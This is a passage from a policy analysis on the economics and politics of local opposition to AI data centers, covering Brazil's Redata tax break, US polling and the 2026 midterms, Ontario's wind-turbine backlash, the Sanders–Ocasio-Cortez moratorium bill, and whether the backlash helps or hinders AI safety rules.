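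There is some evidence that local firms benefit. Park and Bae (2025), in *Data (Center) Economy*, used World Bank surveys of firms in developing countries and found that having data centers in the country was associated with higher sales, profits and labor productivity. They found no such link with firms' costs, which casts doubt on the idea that data centers help by replacing expensive in-house computers. The associations may not be causal, because countries that attract data centers tend to have more reliable electricity and better internet connections, which would help firms anyway.

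If the benefit is real, it gives a national government a reason to want data centers but gives a town much less reason to host one, because firms elsewhere in the country get the same service.

### When the customers are abroad

The argument from use weakens further when the customers are in other countries. Suppose a data center in Brazil sells computing for $100 million a year, and its customers would have paid up to $150 million for it (both figures are invented). If the customers are Brazilian, Brazil gets the $50 million difference, even if the owner is foreign. If they are American, the difference goes to the United States, and Brazil keeps only what the data center spends locally on wages, taxes, power and supplies.

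Even if the customers are Brazilian, Brazil can't credit the whole $50 million to the local data center. Companies there can already rent computing from abroad, and about 60 percent of the country's data goes through foreign data centers. Moving that work to Brazil helps only to the extent that the local service is better, for example through shorter delays, easier compliance with data protection law or lower prices.

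Brazil's government has tried to secure part of this gain through Redata, the tax law of September 2026 for data centers. It will cost an estimated 5.2 billion reais in 2026, according to Política por Inteiro's *Data Centers* (2026), and companies must serve the Brazilian market in return. The draft that the Assembleia Legislativa do Rio Grande do Sul examined required them to reserve 10 percent of capacity for that market. The subcommittee pointed out that any company operating in Brazil would count as a Brazilian customer, including the local subsidiaries of Google and Amazon. A company could also replace the obligation with extra research spending and then send all of a subsidized data center's computing abroad.

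Brazil imported $6.8 billion more in computing and information services than it exported in 2023, and selling computing abroad would narrow that gap. But Brazil would earn less than the full value of those sales, because most of the equipment is imported and the owner's profit may also leave the country.

### What foreign ownership changes

Foreign ownership seems to matter little to the host town. Staffing is low in Virginia, Sweden and Spain, and companies hide their names from both Dutch and American towns. A similar share of the investment also stays nearby, with 14 percent of the spending taking place in Brazil in FGV Projetos' example and roughly 20 percent going to construction in Virginia. A county in Ohio has no more claim on the profits of a company in Seattle than a town in Brazil does.

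Brazil's position differs from that of the United States at the national level. When data centers in Virginia buy servers from outside the state, some of the money goes to American chip designers, whose profits the US government can tax. Brazil pays for the same chips with foreign currency and can tax mainly what happens on its own territory. Ownership isn't always easy to classify, though. The data center company Scala has its headquarters in Brazil, but the American investment firm DigitalBridge founded it.

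Tax breaks raise the same doubts in Brazil as in Georgia and Virginia about whether companies would have built the data centers anyway. Industry calculations suggest that Redata, the Brazilian tax break, cuts the cost of building a data center by about 4 percent, or 21 percent when combined with a proposed cut in state tax. An executive at Tecto, which is planning a data center in Porto Alegre, said the company's strategy was not based on Redata. Large projects also continued after the first version of the tax break lapsed. One executive's remark doesn't show how many projects depend on the tax break, but a company hoping for a subsidy has little reason to say this.

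Countries that import the technology also have to worry about whether they will learn to make any of it. Brazil gave its car industry generous incentives and got assembly plants, while the engineering and the main decisions stayed at foreign headquarters. The subcommittee contrasts this with Norway, which designed its offshore oil rules so that local suppliers took on harder work over time. It also found a possible supplier in Porto Alegre, the state-owned chip company Ceitec, which says it will soon make silicon carbide components for data center power supplies. Ceitec's federal funding over three years is about $40 million, less than a tenth of the cost of AI City's first phase.

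## Does local opposition weaken national support for AI?

Opponents of data centers in Chile and northeastern Brazil took their cases to court. Americans could also vote on theirs, because the local fights of 2026 coincided with that November's elections for Congress and state offices. Those fights might stop particular campuses and also turn the country against AI.

The argument has four steps. A data center causes problems that residents notice, such as noise or higher power bills. Residents who get few jobs from it decide the arrangement is unfair. They come to distrust AI companies and the officials who welcomed them. Finally, they vote against politicians who back AI.

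### Neighbors and everyone else

If seeing the drawbacks up close starts this process, people who live near data centers should view them more negatively than other people do. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026) compared the two groups using a January 2026 Pew survey of 8,512 adults. About 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center, and another 4 percent live that close to a planned one. These neighbors held much the same views as everyone else on how data centers affect the environment, home energy costs and local jobs.

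Pew's five-mile comparison can't show how people feel next door to a new hyperscale campus, though. Only about 14 percent of the area within five miles of a data center is within three kilometers of it, so most of the people Pew counted as neighbors probably never hear the building. Also, 87 percent of operating data centers are in urban areas, while 67 percent of planned ones are in rural areas, where a campus changes its surroundings more.

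Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports a May poll of 6,872 registered voters by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies. Only 8 percent of opponents knew of a data center near their home, which Axios treats as a sign that the anger comes from elsewhere. But Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, gives the same figure for Americans in general. If both figures are right, opponents are as likely as other people to know of a data center nearby, which agrees with Pew's result.

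Most opponents, then, have not lived with the noise or the construction traffic. They can still feel unfairly treated, because the cost of supplying data centers with power spreads across a grid region. In the Milltown poll, 67 percent of voters cited rising energy bills, and 59 percent cited a feeling that the gains from AI will go to companies rather than to them.

Low employment seems to add to that feeling. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". A few focus groups can't show how common the complaint is.

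### What wind turbines cost Ontario's government

The best measurement of the last step, from local anger to lost votes, comes from wind turbines in Ontario, Canada. In 2009 the province's Liberal government passed a law that offered wind developers long contracts at a set price and took away municipalities' power to refuse turbines. Developers built where the wind was strong and landowners would sign. Because communities did not choose whether to get turbines, those with turbines can be fairly compared with those without.

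*Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy* (Stokes 2015) tracks the provincial elections of 2003, 2007 and 2011 in 6,186 precincts of about 350 voters each, across the 26 districts where developers had proposed wind projects. The Liberal share of the vote fell 4 to 5 percentage points more in precincts with a proposed turbine than in precincts without one, and 8 to 10 points more in precincts with a working turbine. As a check, Stokes used wind strength to predict where developers would propose turbines, and estimated a loss of about 8 points within three kilometers of a proposal.

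The vote losses extended to precincts three kilometers from a turbine but were essentially zero at four. Voters mostly punished the government responsible for the policy. The federal Liberal Party, which had no say over it, lost only about a quarter as much.

Stokes estimates that the Liberals lost around 6,050 votes because of the turbines, or about 230 in each of the 26 districts. That may not have changed the result in any district, although the party fell one seat short of a majority. In a 2010 poll, 90 percent of Ontarians had supported wind energy in their region, but the government froze the policy in 2012.

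In Ontario, local opposition to wind power changed policy with no sign that it had first changed majority opinion. Anti-wind groups protested outside campaign events, and the votes they influenced were concentrated in particular districts, where politicians could see them. Supporters were spread across the province and had little reason to vote on the issue.

Ontario may be an extreme case. In the United States, incumbents have on average neither gained nor lost votes where wind farms were built, and early results from Germany show no sizable local backlash. Ontario's government had also taken away the local veto, much as West Virginia has done for data centers. Angry residents have less need to wait for a state election to oppose a project if their county can still block it.

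Even a penalty as large as Ontario's would have a small effect nationally. If each of the roughly 1,500 data centers planned in the United States had 1,000 voters (an invented figure) within three kilometers, and the governing party lost 10 points among them, it would lose 150,000 votes. More than 100 million people vote in a midterm election. The loss could decide a close district, but local disputes would have to influence people who live far from any data center to change national politics.

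### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and many commentators attributed this partly to data centers. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) offers the most systematic evidence. Before the election, the magazine rated every sitting member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) based on their votes and public statements. Thirteen of the 15 House Republicans who lost had booster scores, as did two of the five Republican senators who lost. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated the incumbent senator, whom her ads called "Data Center Darline".

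That 13 of the 15 Republicans who lost were boosters means little unless we know how many of the Republicans who won were boosters too. If 80 percent of all House Republicans in close races were boosters, the expected number among 15 losers would be 12, and 13 or more would occur by chance about 40 percent of the time. If only half were boosters, 13 or more would occur by chance less than one time in 200.

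Newsweek's party averages suggest that the first case is closer to the truth. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers, and Democrats averaged 1.97. Republicans lost broadly in 2026, so any trait common among Republicans would also be common among the losers.

Two Republicans who took the residents' side on data centers also lost. Rob Bresnahan, the Pennsylvania congressman whose bill would shield towns that refuse data centers, is on Newsweek's list of defeated boosters. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to keep households from paying for grid upgrades that data centers require. He lost to Sherrod Brown, whose ads accused him of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state companies.

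Ohio is still the race where the issue most plausibly mattered. *The GOP's Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026) reports that the Senate Republicans' campaign committee wrote in an August memo, later leaked, that data centers, more than anything else in the race, were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck." A committee writing for its own side has less reason to exaggerate the issue's importance than a winner explaining a victory. Clayton Tucker, one such winner, became the first Democrat in 40 years to be elected Texas agriculture commissioner and credited ranchers and farmers worried about water, according to *Data centers: A big loser of the midterms* (The Week, 2026).

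Voters rarely put AI first. In Cygnal's post-election polling, 1 percent said AI drove their vote, the lowest share for any option. But when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

These answers are compatible. A question about the main reason for a vote allows only one answer, and someone angry about an electricity bill would probably choose the cost of living. The 1 percent therefore understates how much data centers mattered. But respondents give up nothing by wanting a crackdown, and they can still vote based on the economy or President Trump.

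Survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts argue in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt them. In their August survey, 65 percent of adults, including 52 percent of Republicans, opposed a data center in their community. The issue could therefore have moved Republican votes, but the survey doesn't link respondents' opinions to their votes. After Democrats won races in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia in 2025, Goldman's *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (2025) likewise noted that no exit polls showed whether data centers had been on voters' minds.

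In Georgia, two Democrats unseated Republicans on the commission that sets electricity rates, so voters there, like those in Ontario, may have punished the officials responsible.

A better test would repeat the Ontario comparison with precincts near proposed campuses. This would be harder because data center companies choose places that are already growing and whose officials have agreed to host them. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

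### What Americans think of AI

Pollsters have mainly asked Americans about AI's pace or its effects. Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and YouGov (2026) asked about its pace, as did the AP-NORC Center in its September poll (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Quinnipiac University asked about its effect on people's day-to-day lives (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about its effect on the country over the next ten years, first in the spring (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*) and again in a later survey (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026).

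| Date in 2026 | Question | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17–23 | Pace of AI's advance | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly | Pew Research Center |
| February–March | Effect on the country over ten years | 42% negative, 17% positive | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| March | More harm or more good in daily life | 55% more harm, up 11 points since April 2025 | Bloomberg |
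| May 9–11 | Pace of AI's advance | 71% too fast, 2% too slowly | YouGov |
| June 16–July 19 | Effect on the country over ten years | 39% negative, 18% positive | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| September | Pace of AI's development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Ortutay and Sanders |

The poll figures on the pace of AI aren't directly comparable, because the pollsters offered different answer choices (Pew included "not sure"). But they don't rise steadily over the months when data centers became a national issue. The concern also crosses party lines. In a YouGov poll that ended on June 1, 71 percent of Democrats, 59 percent of independents and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly.

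In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it about competing with China. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

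American opinion of AI was poor and getting worse well before the midterms. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that people were using AI more even as their views of it worsened.

### Which way the causation runs

Data centers may be making people dislike AI, or people who already dislike AI may be opposing data centers because the centers are nearby and can be voted against. Local opposition weakens national support only in the first case.

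The Annenberg surveys provide the best test. Between the spring and summer surveys, opposition to new local data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent, the largest change on any AI question. Opinion of AI did not fall over the same period, though it should have if data centers were turning people against AI. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 percent, and the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 percent. Both changes were within the margin of error.

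Four months may be too short for one opinion to affect the other. The worsening that Quinnipiac measured took place over the year to March 2026, when views of data centers were probably worsening too. In polls by the news site Heatmap, cited by the writer Andy Masley, registered voters were evenly split on a nearby data center in August 2025, and 71 percent opposed one the following May. Opposition to data centers may have contributed to the worsening views of AI that year, but none of these polls can separate its effect from that of news about job losses or warnings from AI executives.

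Miquel Vila, lead analyst at Data Center Watch, said of data center opponents, "What they oppose is AI." He told Fortune that they see stopping data centers as the way to stop AI. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that physical effects can't be the main objection, since data centers have less support than coal plants, which raise death rates around them. Similarly, in a March Gallup poll, 71 percent opposed a data center in their area, while 53 percent opposed a nuclear plant.

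These comparisons show that opposition is out of proportion to the actual harm. They can't show that opponents are thinking of something other than harm, because someone who wrongly believes that a data center will drain the town's wells is still worried about physical harm. The University of Virginia experiment, in which people judged data centers by their view of the AI industry, is stronger evidence that other concerns matter.

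Masley thinks the backlash is mostly about the buildings and what people believe about them, after years of alarming news coverage. He cites an April Gallup poll that asked opponents to explain their view in their own words. Between 14 and 27 percent mentioned AI, depending on how much two of Gallup's categories overlapped. He adds that Americans like Amazon's warehouses, so they don't seem to be opposing data centers to punish big technology companies. He concedes that his conclusion suits him. One of the polls he cites counts against it somewhat, because respondents viewed an AI data center less favorably than a traditional one.

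The Annenberg surveys support Masley in two ways. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54 percent expected it to harm the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users, yet the two groups opposed a local data center at nearly the same rate (64 and 60 percent). The totals also limit how much of the opposition the second explanation can account for. Since 39 percent were negative about AI and 61 percent opposed a local data center, at least 22 percent of the public, more than a third of all opponents, opposed a data center without expecting AI to be bad for the country on balance.

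Dislike of AI may still have helped opposition to data centers grow, even if dislike of AI did not increase. For example, someone who had disliked AI for years might have started opposing data centers after first hearing of a proposed campus in June. This explanation fits the flat Annenberg numbers as well as Masley's account does. There is therefore good evidence that data centers did not turn Americans against AI in 2026, but mixed evidence on how many opponents of data centers are really objecting to AI.

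### How politicians changed position

Politicians changed their positions more than the public changed its opinion of AI. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, called the state the "epicenter of AI development" in November 2025 and announced a pause on new data centers in August 2026. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, supported building data centers before calling for a one-year moratorium. In Florida, Representative Byron Donalds told opponents that "there ain't no bans coming". A few weeks later, he spent more than $2 million on a single ad promising to protect the state from data centers.

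Democrats changed their positions too. In 2025, Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, celebrated an Amazon data center investment as the largest in the state's history, but he later withdrew fast-track approval for new data centers. His Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, had wanted Pennsylvania to welcome data centers but then came out for a temporary moratorium. In Wisconsin, the Republican candidate for governor, Tom Tiffany, attacked the Democrat as "Data Center David Crowley".

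Both parties could change because the issue doesn't divide their voters much. Mills reports that Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, told a Newsweek webinar after the election that there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted to restrict data centers. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, found that counties were more likely to adopt a restriction after a neighboring county had done so, so officials could see that restricting data centers was safe before they tried it.

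Most of these politicians turned against data centers but not against AI. In Newsweek's ratings, the two parties' averages were close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and far apart only on data centers. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, warned at Newsweek's webinar against treating local votes as a national mandate, because some places want the development.

A pause on permits delays AI companies whatever voters think of AI, much as Ontario's freeze delayed wind developers in a province that liked wind power. Trump still supports data centers, which made it harder for Republicans to convince voters that they had changed their minds. It is also unclear whether changing position helped any candidate win, since Abbott and Shapiro both grew more skeptical of data centers as the vote approached, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won.

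## Does it help or hinder AI safety rules?

Most of the politicians who turned against data centers in 2026 did not turn against AI, so local opposition may do little for AI safety rules. Safety rules here are laws about the most capable AI models, which can require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, report serious incidents, open its work to outside auditors, or keep a model's abilities below some limit. The European Union's AI Act already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains.

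Much of what the press calls AI legislation does not concern AI safety. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects including deepfakes, biased decision-making systems and rogue AI. A pause on building permits isn't a safety rule either, unless lifting it depends on one.

### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

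Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York proposed such a pause on March 25, 2026. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cools its hardware with liquid. An ordinary rack uses about 10 kilowatts, so these criteria mostly apply to AI facilities.

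From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building such a site, or upgrade an existing one. The halt would last until Congress had passed laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they are safe and effective and don't threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity"
- workers share in the gains from AI and robotics, with policies to prevent job losses
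- new data centers don't raise consumers' power bills or harm the environment, get no subsidies, create union jobs, and face approval or rejection by the communities they affect

One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. The power to reject a project would give host communities the binding right to refuse that free, prior and informed consent requires. Few American towns have that right now.

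The bill's stated reasons are mostly about AI rather than data centers. Of its 16 findings, only one, on Meta's Louisiana campus, describes a data center's footprint. The rest quote executives and scientists on job losses, surveillance, human extinction or the need for regulation.

As a safety rule, though, the bill leaves a lot out. It names no agency, tests or standard for approving a model. The review would come before release, so a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally. The Department of Energy would have to publish quarterly figures on each data center's water, noise, wages and jobs, but nobody would have to report incidents involving models. Later laws would have to fill these gaps.

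Some of the conditions are close to impossible to meet if read literally, because almost any large new data center on a crowded grid raises somebody's power bill a little. But one Congress can't bind the next, so a later Congress could repeal the moratorium even if none of the conditions had been met. The pressure to pass a safety law would come from the halt in construction, which AI companies would badly want to end.

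The bill also bans exports of chips and computers for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Since those laws would have to cover workers and host communities as well as safety, few countries would probably qualify.

The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee the day Sanders introduced it, and it seems to have gone no further. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported at the time that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Ocasio-Cortez's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), has the same terms. If the bills haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January, they will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, but President Trump supports data centers and could veto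 the bill.

### Local fights as leverage

The writer and organizer Astra Taylor and the environmental policy advocate Saul Levin argue in The Guardian's *The fight against AI datacenters isn't just about tech* (2026) that blocking data centers gives ordinary people leverage over AI companies, which they can use to push for democratic control of AI and for safety rules. Taylor also told The New Republic that Americans are frustrated partly because data centers go up without residents' knowledge and consent. Aaron Regunberg makes a similar case in Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), calling a moratorium "the only leverage we have".

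The federal bill is some evidence for them. Ocasio-Cortez defended it by pointing to more than 100 communities that had already adopted moratoriums, and said in a clip aired by Democracy Now! that Congress had a moral obligation to stand with them. Local fights gave a safety proposal a constituency it would otherwise have lacked.

But a pause only provides leverage if someone can offer to lift it in return for a concession. A county board can trade its pause for a fire station or a noise limit, but not for a federal testing law, because neither the board nor AI companies can pass one. Congress could make that kind of trade, and so could a state legislature that controlled both building permits and rules for AI companies.

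The opponents may not want to make the trade either. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that more than 800 groups in 49 states oppose some 1,500 planned data centers, in separate fights over different concerns. A group that formed to protect its wells has no reason to drop its opposition once Congress requires audits of AI models.

Even supporters of a national pause want it for different purposes. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, from a research group critical of the technology industry, proposes a time-limited pause so that states, localities and utility commissions can write rules for data centers. It also proposes that any federal law leave stricter local rules in force. These measures would protect host communities but place no requirements on AI models.

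Holly Buck disagrees from the left. In Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), she calls a moratorium "a terrible idea" that would probably worsen the concentration of wealth its supporters want to stop. This could happen if companies that already own data centers faced no new competitors and charged more for their computing. The Sanders bill demands that AI companies share their wealth, but Congress would still have to pass laws to make them do so.

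### Schneier's "starting point"

In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders accept that towns have good reasons to object, but they think AI companies could lose many of these fights without serious harm. They put this year's American spending on data center infrastructure at about $750 billion, roughly half the size of the enterprise software market, which the companies hope to capture along with much else. The companies would rather argue about how fast they build than about how schools or hospitals should use their products.

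Schneier and Sanders also find that opponents mostly defeat speculative, early-stage proposals. Well-funded projects can overcome local opposition. In Saline Township, Michigan, local officials voted against the Stargate campus, the developers sued the town of 3,000 people, and a settlement let the project go ahead.

They want people who start with data centers to go on to demand state regulation of AI, taxes on AI computing, and AI developed under public control. This program is broader than safety rules and in one respect hostile to such rules. They think the election fight over AI safety is mostly marketing, because both sides profit from the idea that their products are dangerously powerful.

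A company's motives for supporting a rule don't determine whether the rule would work, however. An incident-reporting law binds a company equally whether it backed the law for publicity or out of conviction. It is also unclear how many opponents of data centers would take up other AI issues. A zoning fight brings people to meetings they would not otherwise attend, but most of the groups formed around a particular site, and many will presumably dissolve when the developer leaves.

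### Attention and credibility

Masley worries about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but he leans toward thinking that the backlash is neutral or somewhat harmful for safety, though he is open about how unsure he is. He claims that most opponents are thinking about the buildings, and he also argues that data center bans could draw voters' attention away from safety rules. If one candidate wanted strict rules to prevent AI catastrophes and another wanted to ban data centers, he suspects voters would see the second as tougher on AI. Once a politician has passed a moratorium, a bill on AI models may look like an unnecessary second AI bill.

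The polls so far offer little evidence that concern about data centers is displacing concern about AI. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points in 2026, while the share wanting more AI regulation stayed about the same. The surveys don't measure how legislators spend their time, though, and a legislature that spends its session on water and zoning may well never get to AI model testing.

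Masley also thinks that false claims about data centers mislead people about AI itself, because someone who believes that a chatbot wastes huge amounts of water to produce nonsense won't take seriously the possibility that it could become dangerously capable, and may never try it. But in the same Annenberg surveys, people who hadn't used AI were much more likely than heavy users to expect it to harm the country. They may have been thinking of waste or job losses, though, and those concerns wouldn't necessarily lead them to support audits.

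His last point is that people who warn about catastrophe from AI need to be trusted, because they are asking others to believe something that sounds like science fiction, so they shouldn't repeat statistics they know are wrong. This rule seems right to me, and it doesn't require safety advocates to side with developers. They could correct an exaggerated claim about water and still support a town that wants to see its tax agreement.

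### How much would a ban slow AI down?

Some safety advocates would welcome slower AI development, whatever residents' reasons for objecting. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, estimates that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley, who cites the figure, notes that it assumes no blocked project is built elsewhere.

A rough calculation gives a longer delay. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at a single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Suppose the whole industry's capacity grows that fast, and a ban leaves it short by some share at the end of the year. The time it takes to catch up is:

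delay = 7 months × log₂(1 / (1 − share lost))

| Share of capacity planned for the state (invented) | Blocked projects built elsewhere on time | Share lost | Delay in capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 2% | 6 days |
| 2% | 90% | 0.2% | 15 hours |
| 20% | None | 20% | 2¼ months |
| 20% | 90% | 2% | 6 days |

Narayanan's figure corresponds to losing about a tenth of a percent of capacity. It may be lower than the figure in the first row because progress also comes from better methods, and a company short of computing power can cut other uses before research. An estimate of hours seems reasonable for a state that the industry hardly uses, but it looks too low for Texas or Virginia if the blocked projects really stayed unbuilt.

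Many projects that one community blocks would be built elsewhere. After Memphis residents resisted one project, the developer moved it across the state line to Mississippi, but AI Now points out that it still affects the same people's air and water. AI Now argues that the federal government can deal with this problem effectively. The Manhattan Institute's *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth* also says that if one state doesn't build, another will, but concludes that government control over data centers is largely an illusion. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, warned that New York's pause risked slowing American AI. That seems unlikely unless many projects stay unbuilt.

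Moving does delay a company. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a $3 billion data center takes one to two years to build and a $10 billion to $30 billion site takes two to three. A company that loses a half-finished campus could therefore lose years, while one that loses a rezoning vote may lose only the months it spent on permits. Local opponents' wins are mostly in rezoning votes, but the federal bill would also stop half-finished campuses.

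The effect of a ban also depends on which data centers it stops. According to Masley, companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen campuses, and no local refusal has yet stopped one of them. Blocking other data centers, he argues, makes AI slower and more expensive to use without affecting the training runs that worry him. Training and use are probably less separate than he suggests, because companies can shift many of their chips between the two, and customers' payments help fund the next model. If computing for customers ran short, a company would have to give up either some revenue or some research. Still, a company racing its rivals would probably cut its biggest training runs last.

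Local bans could also make safety rules harder to enforce. An inspector can find a campus that draws a gigawatt and gives off a lot of heat, but Masley worries that pressure on large sites will scatter the computing into smaller buildings. Many local measures apply only above 25 megawatts, which gives developers a reason to build just below that size. Scattering is a bigger problem for rules on how people use AI than for rules on training, because the need to pack chips closely together limits how far companies can spread out a training run.

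A national ban would be on a larger scale. The commentators Koopman and Frazier argue in *The problem with pausing data centers* that pausing data centers means pausing AI, and that this would ration progress through politics rather than give safety work more time. They are probably right that a federal halt would slow AI a great deal, particularly if it banned upgrades. Companies would then look abroad, where a US safety law might be harder to enforce. The bill's export controls would block much of that move, and Masley thinks the backlash might be good for safety only if it leads to a national moratorium with strict export controls.

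Brookings argues that a moratorium works only if officials use it to gather data, make the industry more transparent and bring companies, legislators and residents together. A delay of a few hours or days is too short to do any of this.

### The industry's money

AI companies and their investors have put money into elections as well as lawsuits. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It reportedly received $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and $50 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and began with $140 million to support "pro-AI candidates". Employees of the leading AI companies organized the Guardrails Alliance to push for more oversight, but it relies on small donations and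 has far less money.

Brookings suggests that the industry's donors recognize that the local movement could spread into national AI policy. That may explain some of the later giving, but Leading the Future started in August 2025, before most of the local bans, and its purpose is to address AI policy in general. The $140 million is only about 0.02 percent of this year's spending on data center infrastructure. Masley infers from the companies' modest spending against local opposition that the opposition doesn't worry them much.

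Schneier and Sanders report that PACs linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions on opposite sides of the AI safety question in a Democratic congressional primary in New York. So safety rules already have wealthy supporters and opponents, neither of whom depend on the people at zoning hearings. Residents' anger could still help the rules by making candidates wary of accepting the industry's support. It could also hurt them if companies that feel under attack everywhere decide to fight every new rule.

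### Why voters might block AI laws without passing safer ones

*When the Middle Class Undermines Progress* (Denisenko and Sonin, 2026) models support for a reform that makes regulation friendlier to AI among voters who don't know whether AI will leave them better or worse off. In the model, a larger middle class makes such a reform harder to pass.

Uncertainty can defeat a reform that would benefit most voters. In an invented example, 40 of 100 voters know that a reform will bring them $1,000 each. The other 60 know only that 20 of them will gain $1,000 and 40 will lose $1,000. Each of the 60 has an expected loss of about $333, so they vote against the reform and it fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 people would have gained.

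More information can reduce support for a policy. Suppose 45 voters will gain $3,000 and 55 will lose $1,000, but nobody knows who is in which group. Everyone expects to gain $800 on average and votes yes. If a trial then reveals who the losers are, 55 people vote no. Denisenko and Sonin find that regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI under a regulator's supervision, meet resistance for a similar reason.

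The same logic could apply to a host community. If a county publishes a map of where the noise will fall, a comfortable majority for a project may become a majority against it. The earlier support would not have been consent, because residents didn't know what they were agreeing to. Denisenko and Sonin also find that compensation is most effective politically when the welfare case for it is weakest, which is a reason not to judge a payment to residents by the votes it wins.

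The model is about blocking laws that favor AI, and it doesn't predict that the same voters would pass laws requiring tests or audits. If they block a reform, the existing law stays in place, which leaves AI companies almost as free as before in a country with few rules for advanced AI models. The model is also theoretical, and nobody seems to have tested it on votes about data centers.

### Has local opposition changed a safety law?

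There seems to be no recorded case in which opposition to data centers strengthened or weakened an AI safety law. The Sanders bill would have been the closest case if it had passed.

State responses have dealt with data centers, and the measures in New York, Texas and Pennsylvania don't require anyone to test an AI model. The rules New York is writing during its pause are meant to protect the environment and the grid, according to Fortune. Texas has frozen grid approvals until the state completes an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026). In Pennsylvania, Governor Josh Shapiro proposed standards that developers must meet to get faster permits and tax incentives. The state House voted 134–68 in June to put them into law, but the Senate didn't act.

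Local opposition to data centers could also hinder AI safety rules. The December 2025 federal executive order against state AI laws made an exception for state laws on data centers. The politics make it plausible that local opposition led to that exception, but nobody has shown that it did. If Congress passed a law on the same terms, residents could keep their moratoriums on data centers, but states could lose the power to require testing or incident reports from companies that train AI models.
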